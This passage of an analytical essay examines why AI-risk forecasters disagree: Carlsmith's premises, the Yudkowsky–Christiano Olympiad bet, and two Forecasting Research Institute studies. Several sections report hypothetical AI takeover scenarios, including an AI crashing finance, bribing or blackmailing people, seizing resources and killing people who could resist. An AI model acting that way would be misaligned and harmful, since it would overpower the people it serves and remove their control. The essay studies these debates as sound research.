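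The downward bias matters for locating the disagreement because it apparently reduced the two men's totals by different factors. Kokotajlo's product is about a third lower than his actual estimate, while Garfinkel's is about four-fifths lower than the couple of percent he would have guessed. Their overall judgments differ by a factor of roughly 30, while their products differ by a factor of 108.

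### Routes the list leaves out

A list of premises also covers only one route to catastrophe. Soares thought some of the risk lay outside Carlsmith's premises but didn't at first say where. Carlsmith suggested three possibilities: developers might unintentionally release an unsafe system, even if it didn't look attractive to use; someone might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive; or safety might be easy and people might botch it anyway. Soares replied that he mostly meant the first. Carlsmith doubted that these routes made up close to half of the risk. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, put the risk at 30% using Carlsmith's premises and at 35–40% when he included every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

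A Bayesian network can include routes to catastrophe that a premise list leaves out. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that safety is hard, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it is hard and 5% if it is easy. A premise list that requires safety to be hard gives 0.60 × 30%, or 18%. A network adds the chance of catastrophe when safety is easy, which is 0.40 × 5%, or 2%, for a total of 20%.

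The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, whose members included Cottier, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to build a network of this kind from the 2019 diagram. Its nodes are disputed questions, such as how suddenly AI abilities will improve, and outcomes, such as people losing control of AI. Users can enter a disagreement as two different probabilities for the same node and see how much the probability of the outcome changes, as Nina and Omar could with BARD.

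The team covered far more of the debate than Carlsmith had, from analogies with human evolution to the effects of safety research, and built a first version of the software that could take probability estimates. They hoped the model would lead to better discussions. But in a comment that appears to be about this project, Englander wrote that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation of experts' judgments. A network like this can list possible cruxes, but it can't show which one divides two people who disagree until both have entered their own estimates.

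### What Carlsmith and Soares found by writing to each other

Carlsmith replied to Soares's comments point by point, and their exchange covered details that could not be expressed in six numbers. Both men thought a lot depended on warnings. Soares expected society to waste any warning it got. He gave the example of the coronavirus pandemic, after which he did not expect governments to ban dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had produced a strong reaction against nuclear power.

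Carlsmith then described a case in which an AI crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people, and the world regains control by shutting down the entire internet. He expected research bans and intense international coordination to follow. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds. But he didn't think such an attack would happen, because the AI would have to be capable of that much destruction without being capable of killing everyone, and he thought AI would pass through that range of capability too quickly. For this case at least, their disagreement had shifted from how society would respond to a warning to whether the warning would come, a question forecasters can work on separately.

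Soares and Carlsmith did not find a single crux that explained their whole disagreement. Soares wrote several times that he wasn't sure where the real disagreement lay. Carlsmith's best guess was that he gave more weight than Soares to optimistic answers on many separate questions, including how hard safety is, how suddenly AI will improve and how competent governments are. Soares was more than 90% confident of the pessimistic answer to many of these, and the differences added up. If that is right, searching for one decisive question would have misled them.

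### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the search for a bet

In late 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of long written debates with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and other researchers. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could do scientific work powerful enough to protect the world without also becoming dangerously goal-directed. Yudkowsky thought the two were very hard to separate, while Ngo was less sure.

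The debate with Christiano was about the pace of change. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected AI to transform the economy quickly but fairly smoothly, with large visible effects before any AI could take over. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump. They spent part of the debate arguing about what Christiano's view implied. Yudkowsky kept saying that Christiano should have been surprised, given his view, by AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano objected. By the recognition test from the first section, they had not yet agreed on what they disagreed about.

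A bet would have forced each of them to say what he expected, but they had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own:

- Fairly ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year.
- The world economy doubles within four years at some point before the world ends.
- Someone spends $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion before the world had faced the danger from AI. He did offer a bet on economic growth in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where he gave at least a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the end of the world was close, which would leave him little time to collect.

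Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

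Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money, and Christiano measured it in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. Both thought it much more likely that no AI would win gold. Even using Yudkowsky's own estimate of 16%, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about a twentieth of a bit, so neither could expect to learn much about whose judgment was better.

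Before the result, Christiano wrote that the bet mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. Other questions would have tested their beliefs about those subjects, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one they disagreed about, so they bet on a question only loosely connected to their underlying disagreement.

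He did commit to changing his mind. If an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. If an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both probabilities by less.

Even a question about a mathematics contest needed a lot of interpretation. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano posted detailed rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Under these rules, developers had to finalize their system before seeing the problems, and it would get no partial credit. He and Yudkowsky had never settled whether an attempt on the same problems later in the year would count.

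In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025)). The president of the Olympiad confirmed Google's score. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. The 2022 forecasting tournament had also asked about AI winning gold.

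Yudkowsky won the bet, but neither system solved the sixth problem, which Christiano had thought AI was least likely to solve. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts more weight on the method, because both companies used general language models without the specialized mathematical software of earlier attempts. Christiano had thought a traditional theorem-proving program might win gold in a lucky year, so he was probably wrong about the kind of system as well as the date.

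This was the result for which Christiano had promised to change his mind less. He confirmed the medal but didn't mention his forecasts for 2040 or a hard takeoff, so his confirmation doesn't show whether he changed them as promised. His 2022 post contains no similar promise from Yudkowsky. One reader who returned to the discussion while the market was being decided had lost track of which beliefs had produced the disagreement.

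## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even one forecast they disagreed about. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute searched for such questions with far more people. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast outcomes ranging from AI spending to human extinction. They could win prizes for explaining their reasons well.

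Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers in a summary of the AI results that she wrote with the institute, but the summary's table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with one of the tournament's organizers, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger and Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of expert opinion on these risks and found none. Existing estimates of "AI risk" covered anything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. The organizers therefore spent about six months writing definitions, so that any disagreements among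 participants would be about the same events.

### Stages and payments

The tournament had four stages.

1. Each person privately gave forecasts.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all fields, and everyone revised.
3. The organizers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised a last time.

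Every participant answered the questions about existential risk and a random selection of 45 shorter-term ones. They gave reasons at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

For short-term questions, the organizers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really think. One simple rule of this kind gives a forecast *q* a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

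p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q equals p. If Ana thinks an event has a 10% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.13 for saying 30% and 0.10 for saying 0%.

No such rule can motivate people when the answer won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments work badly for existential risk because feedback comes so slowly. They proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for accurately predicting what others will forecast. On each long-term question, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Ben might give 42% as his own view and predict 1% for superforecasters and 5% for experts. Only the two predictions would affect his score.

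Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answers. If that group is accurate, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. Karger and colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions. They offered one group no reward for accuracy, rewarded another using a proper scoring rule, and rewarded a third for predicting superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. But reciprocal scoring works only with a suitable target group, and it can't reward someone who is right about 2100 when everyone else is wrong.

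On the tournament's long-term questions, participants were rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts but not for their own probabilities, which are the headline figures. Hadshar's description of the long-term forecasts as incentivized is therefore true only of the predictions about other people.

### How far apart the groups were

In the tournament, an AI *catastrophe* meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Extinction* meant AI wiping out humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, which would also include a permanent collapse with a million survivors. The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

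| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Dividing the extinction figures for 2100 by the catastrophe figures gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Medians are only a rough guide to individual views, but the main disagreement seems to be about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. On a logarithmic scale, as used for Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, that question accounts for about five-sixths of the gap in the extinction forecasts.

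This helps in judging which arguments matter. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. That is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than catastrophe, but the two groups apparently made similar allowances for it. Other arguments in the teams' summaries affect the likelihood of both outcomes. Some participants thought AI progress would need new breakthroughs, or that people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems. Others thought people would hand over control because it would be much more efficient, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

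Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher estimates for every risk. Past impacts provide a base rate for asteroids, but no such record exists for AI. Still, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is. Karger noted another possible explanation, that some people expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

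### Agreement about the near future

Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found large differences between their median forecasts on only a few short-term questions. Experts and superforecasters also had fairly similar expectations of the technology. The experts expected an AI with a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

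When forecasters agree on a short-term question, its answer can't help decide who is right about 2100. In Heuer's terms, the answer isn't diagnostic. Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that at least some of the short-term questions had failed as early warning signs. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions in 2025.

Outside the questions about risk, one of the sharpest disagreements was about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%. We can check whether this disagreement was a crux using a survey after the tournament, in which respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if such growth, or AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, arrives by 2070.

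| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AI can replace all human labor by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Assuming explosive growth closes about half the gap between the groups on a logarithmic scale, but the gap test must also include the case without such growth. If the groups' growth forecasts for 2100 also held for 2070, their extinction forecasts without explosive growth would have to be about 0.2% and 1.7%, which are still eight times apart. The superforecasters were almost certain that explosive growth would not happen, so they would have expected the answer to resolve very little of the disagreement. These figures are rough because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

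The two groups agreed more about priorities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending on any of the risks.

### Four months of argument

The organizers had expected discussion to bring people's forecasts together. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, which moved it slightly further from the experts' original estimate. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

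Persuasion may not explain even the shift in the experts' forecasts. Karger pointed out that AI safety was attracting more attention in the news at the time, which could have reassured the experts. The disagreement narrowed by a statistically significant amount, but the test treated the forecasts as independent even though the participants had spent months talking to one another.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the full report on the tournament, called the failure to converge the most puzzling scientific question to come out of it. An ideal Bayesian treats another informed person's opinion as evidence. Suppose an expert at 6% meets a superforecaster at 0.5%, and each considers the other's judgment as good as their own. A simple way to give both equal weight is to multiply their odds and take the square root, which puts both people at about 1.8%. Aumann's theorem also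 predicts agreement, but only under strict conditions. In the tournament, the experts ended well above 1.8%, while the superforecasters started below it and went lower.

In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants behaved more like people looking for evidence that they were already right than like ideal Bayesians. People have less reason to be careful with a forecast for 2100 than with one for 2024, because a bad forecast for 2100 won't embarrass them any time soon. This account fits the findings that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long term and overestimated how worried others were.

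The first finding is weak evidence, because a sincere and careful forecaster who expects AI's abilities to grow exponentially would also predict little danger at first and a great deal later. The second is harder to dismiss, since participants could check each other's forecasts. However, people often assume that others share their opinions, even when they have no motive to deceive themselves. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters didn't move toward the experts.

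The stalemate is less puzzling if each side had reasons to distrust the other's judgment, because a Bayesian who thinks another person's forecast contains no information has no reason to update on it. The superforecasters had shown their accuracy only on questions that resolve within two years, and many of the experts had presumably chosen their field because its risks worried them. Karger described a typical failed exchange in which an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

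### Objections and possible tests

Some critics doubt that the forecasts mean much. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When it showed the same people the odds of several rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million. In a later version without the rarest examples, several people simply chose the lowest odds on the list, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but nobody had tried the experiment on them when Karger gave the interview. A follow-up could randomly assign them to answer in percentages or in odds, with or without examples. If the gap between experts and superforecasters changed greatly with the format, part of it would be a disagreement about how to use small numbers.

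Another objection is that the experts who signed up were unusually worried. According to the full report, as quoted by readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The effective altruism movement treats AI risk as a priority. One reader suspected that people who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world are open to strange ideas, and therefore readier to accept arguments for AI risk.

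Selection could also have biased the results in the other direction. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks, and three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks negligible. A follow-up could measure the bias by drawing names at random from a fixed list, such as people who have published computer science papers, and surveying them briefly before inviting them to a longer project. The organizers had no such list. They recruited through professional networks and chose from about 500 applicants.

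The tournament also included few machine-learning specialists. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, and the organizers counted people at think tanks as well as in laboratories as experts. Participants on both sides complained that their opponents knew little about the technology. A larger sample could show whether people who build AI systems give different forecasts from people who study the risks, and a short technical quiz could show whether forecasts vary with technical knowledge within each group.

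According to the same readers, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left early. The tournament couldn't record how their views changed after they left, so it may have understated how much the experts would have updated. Karger agreed that this was a serious problem for measuring persuasion, but thought the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway. Dropout is less of a problem for the final forecasts, because those who stayed changed theirs little. A shorter project that paid people more to finish would help to settle how much dropout mattered.

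Participants most often complained that the discussion was thin. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for a reply, and never got to know their team of about a dozen people, who mostly used anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up a call. Karger, who followed the discussions, found some excellent and thought others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing" about something they didn't understand.

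Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, which suggests that more of the same discussion would not have helped. But they may have been the most committed to their views, and a long comment thread is different from a good conversation. Karger thought the organizers should have asked fewer questions and guided the arguments more. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute proposed a tightly structured adversarial collaboration, with short-term questions as the agreed tests. The institute put much of this into practice in 2023, with 22 people discussing only AI.

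## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to the tournament from April 1 to May 31, 2023, to learn why the tournament's participants had failed to persuade one another. It recruited two small groups with sharply opposed views, paid them by the hour and provided moderators. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

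### Participants and procedure

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. For the other group, the organizers wanted 11 people who would probably give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of these people also had good forecasting records.

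Because of how participants were selected, the results can't show what either camp as a whole believes. The skeptics had given low forecasts despite taking part in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments, so they were probably harder to persuade than intelligent people new to the subject. The concerned participants were people whom others expected to argue the case well. The project was therefore a demanding test of whether good advocates can persuade experienced skeptics.

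Before the discussions began, the organizers asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. The organizers arranged this extra preparation only for the skeptics.

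Most of the debate took place on an online forum built for the project. Moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

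### What counted as a catastrophe

The main task was to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Either of two outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an unrecoverable collapse. This means that, starting before 2100, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years.

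One skeptic calculated that an economy of that size would be at least 99% smaller than today's, which implied that at least about 85% of the world's people had died. The same skeptic had initially missed that a disaster before 2100 would also meet the definition if it left a small number of survivors who died out in 2120 or 2220.

The definition was much looser about causes. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A skeptic with the alias Blake, discussing a related question with the same wording, expected AI to become so widespread that it was hard to imagine a disaster, other than an asteroid strike, in which it played no major part.

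### How the forecasts moved

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, leaving aside one who corrected a typing error.

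Much of this movement had little to do with the other side's arguments. GPT-4 had just become available, regulators and the public were beginning to respond, and by the end of the project many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk. Three of the six concerned participants who moved cited responses like these. Their forecasts fell by 30, 5 and 3 points, making up 38 points of the group's total fall of 55. However, the effects of outside events and discussion are hard to separate. The participant who moved by 3 points had left regulation out of their original reasoning, and conversations during the project may have led them to include it.

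Two others changed their forecasts in response to evidence or argument. One, who had compared the arrival of advanced AI to that of *Homo sapiens*, lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that our species' record of driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. Another went from 65% to 55% after the discussions drew attention to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out. The sixth gave no reason.

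The skeptics' forecasts changed very little in percentage points, but some changed by large multiples. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because of a new worry about the period when AIs would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior to them. Another started at 0.000001%, but estimated on a call that there was about an even chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. This implied that the forecast was too low, and the skeptic multiplied it by ten, then later by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

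A third skeptic assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and multiplied them. The result was about 100 times smaller than the skeptic's forecast of 0.2%, and they lowered the forecast to 0.1%. Soares would presumably have attributed the small result to the number of premises.

The project had no comparison group of people who made the same forecasts over the same two months without discussing them. Such a group would have helped separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news.

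### Whether the two sides understood each other

Some critics of the tournament suspected that its participants had failed to converge because they didn't understand one another's arguments. At the end of the project, the organizers tested this by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side.

The answers were broadly similar whichever group wrote them. Concerned participants could report that skeptics thought extinction would require many separate failures, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain why making AI safe might be technically difficult, why competition might make developers careless, and why an AI might seek power whatever its ultimate goal. Blake wrote one of these answers in the voice of an exasperated opponent, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

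Each side's summary also left out some of the other side's arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of the project noticed that the skeptics had omitted the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The concerned group's summary, as the researchers organized it, lacked two of the skeptics' points: that there is little evidence AIs will want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction.

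Rosenberg and colleagues consider both missing points, the goals of advanced AI and the speed of its development, to be among the main sources of the disagreement. But participants could name only three arguments, so they had to leave something out, and some raised these points elsewhere. One concerned participant thought the skeptics' most helpful argument was about how long businesses would take to integrate AI into the economy.

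A bigger weakness is that the researchers, not the participants, judged whether the summaries were accurate, which falls short of the standard Tetlock and Clark recommend. Participants practiced summarizing each other's views on their calls, but nobody asked them directly whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group in general and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

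The report's summary calls the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate", while its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" is more accurate. The project makes it unlikely that the skeptics had simply never heard the arguments, but a person can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Different expectations about the long term

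Different expectations about what would happen by 2030, another possible explanation, apparently don't account for most of the disagreement between the two groups. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed both groups about longer-term outcomes. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They measured well-being by how people in the median country, recently Bolivia at 5.7, rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives each group's median probabilities.

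| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI or people using it cut the population by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
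| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is below 4, mainly because people misuse it | 4% | 2% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is below 4, mainly for other reasons | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The concerned group thought extinction was more likely than the skeptics did, but also gave the best outcome almost three times the probability that skeptics did. Skeptics put more weight on undramatic futures, such as one where powerful AI exists but isn't widely used because it is too expensive or governments decide against it.

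The two groups' medians differ most in the first two rows, by factors in the hundreds. For extinction caused by people deliberately using AI, the medians differ by a factor of less than 20. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about what AI would do without human direction.

The skeptics gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, close to the concerned group's 88%. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three skeptics answered "never".

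Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars. Robots might develop much more slowly than software, and an AI would need them to control physical resources. AI might also run out of useful data to learn from, although two skeptics said they would reconsider if it could learn from sensory experience as people do. Concerned participants thought an AI could manage without robots by working through computer systems, or by bribing or blackmailing people to act for it. They also expected AI that matched human researchers to speed up the development of its successors.

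The two groups also disagreed about whether a very capable AI would have any reason to kill everyone. Skeptics argued that an AI could have a huge range of goals, only a small share of which would require human extinction. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. One skeptic gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek to exterminate humanity, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find that too high.

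Concerned participants replied that an AI could kill people without hating them. It might use up the resources they depend on, or kill them because they could fight back. Skeptics hoped that AI would absorb human values from the human data it learned from. A concerned participant with the alias Stella answered that a system can imitate human behavior without thinking as humans do, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without reproducing its thoughts. Such a system might behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Stella also doubted that building a safe but limited AI would be enough, because it might be unable to stop a dangerous one that someone else built later.

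### A thousand years of bad outcomes

The researchers then asked how likely AI was, in different periods, to cause at least one of the survey's worst outcomes: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or well-being below 4.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

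(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours highlighted this result in its newsletter, noting that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. On this measure, the groups mostly disagree about timing. The concerned group expects almost all of the danger to come this century, while skeptics spread it over the whole millennium.

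However, this question also covers milder outcomes, and its period is longer than the main question's. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the skeptics'. For any of the bad outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over 1,000 years. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the narrowing comes from including milder outcomes. In percentage points, including them widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrows it to 10. The claim that the groups agree about the long run is reasonable, but whether the milder outcomes or the longer period mainly explains the agreement depends on how one measures disagreement.

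The similar totals could also partly reflect shared ignorance. Someone who has very little idea what AI will do by 3023 has good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, and two people who avoid them will give similar answers even if they disagree about the arguments about AI.

### Takeovers that people survive

One objection to the project's main question is that it leaves out many futures that worry people. If an AI seized control of the world and kept several billion people alive, that would not normally count as an existential catastrophe under that question, however badly the AI treated them. Carlsmith, by contrast, thought that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity would almost certainly be one.

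The concerned participant who went from 65% to 55% also gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that doesn't lead to extinction. The two new figures add up to the original 65%, so this person was apparently no more confident than before that humans would stay in control.

As a check, the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among skeptics and 32% among concerned participants. Skeptics thought AI was much more likely to kill most people than to end humanity, perhaps because some people would survive in remote areas or because society would respond in time. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the groups was about a third smaller than on the original question. Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a small number of people would survive.

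But the check doesn't answer the objection, because an AI could take over without killing 60% of humanity. The question about when AI will displace humans as the main force comes closer to addressing it, and the groups' median dates were 405 years apart. But some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad, so their dates are not forecasts of a catastrophe. Future researchers could ask directly how likely people are to lose control of their future against their will.

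### Slow change and the fate of less intelligent species

The report's last explanation is that the groups differ in their general view of the world. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes years to spread, people react to threats, and predictions of sudden upheaval mostly fail. Concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans spread across the world.

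A concerned participant, alias Teshi, called the difference "default-success" versus "default-failure". Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a low probability of extinction. Concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low probability of survival, and so a high probability of extinction. Soares had shown that the calculation can be turned around in this way, and multiplying alone can't settle which list is right.

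Concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more than skeptics did, as one exchange on the forum shows. Blake asked why an AI that was essentially immortal would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifetime. A moderator, who admitted to speculating, replied that the universe is expanding, so the resources within an AI's reach shrink every year, and that humans who had built one such AI might build a rival. Flint, another skeptic, answered that nearly all of those resources are outside the Earth, so the AI should leave the planet. Blake doubted that anything so intelligent would roam the universe in pursuit of some narrow purpose, and nobody could point to an observation that would settle any of these questions.

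A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's account offered a simpler explanation for the groups' different styles of argument. Nobody has built an AI that exceeds human abilities in every area, a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains that run without people. A skeptic can simply point to this record, but anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why the future will be different, which usually takes several steps. Concerned participants might therefore rely on long arguments because their position requires them, rather than because they generally prefer that kind of reasoning.

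Another reader thought this was probably right but didn't help the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why people have to make them. This reader also thought it a very bad sign that the arguments had failed to persuade people with proven forecasting skill, who had little to lose by changing their minds. But the organizers chose the skeptics partly for their low forecasts, which makes this weaker evidence.

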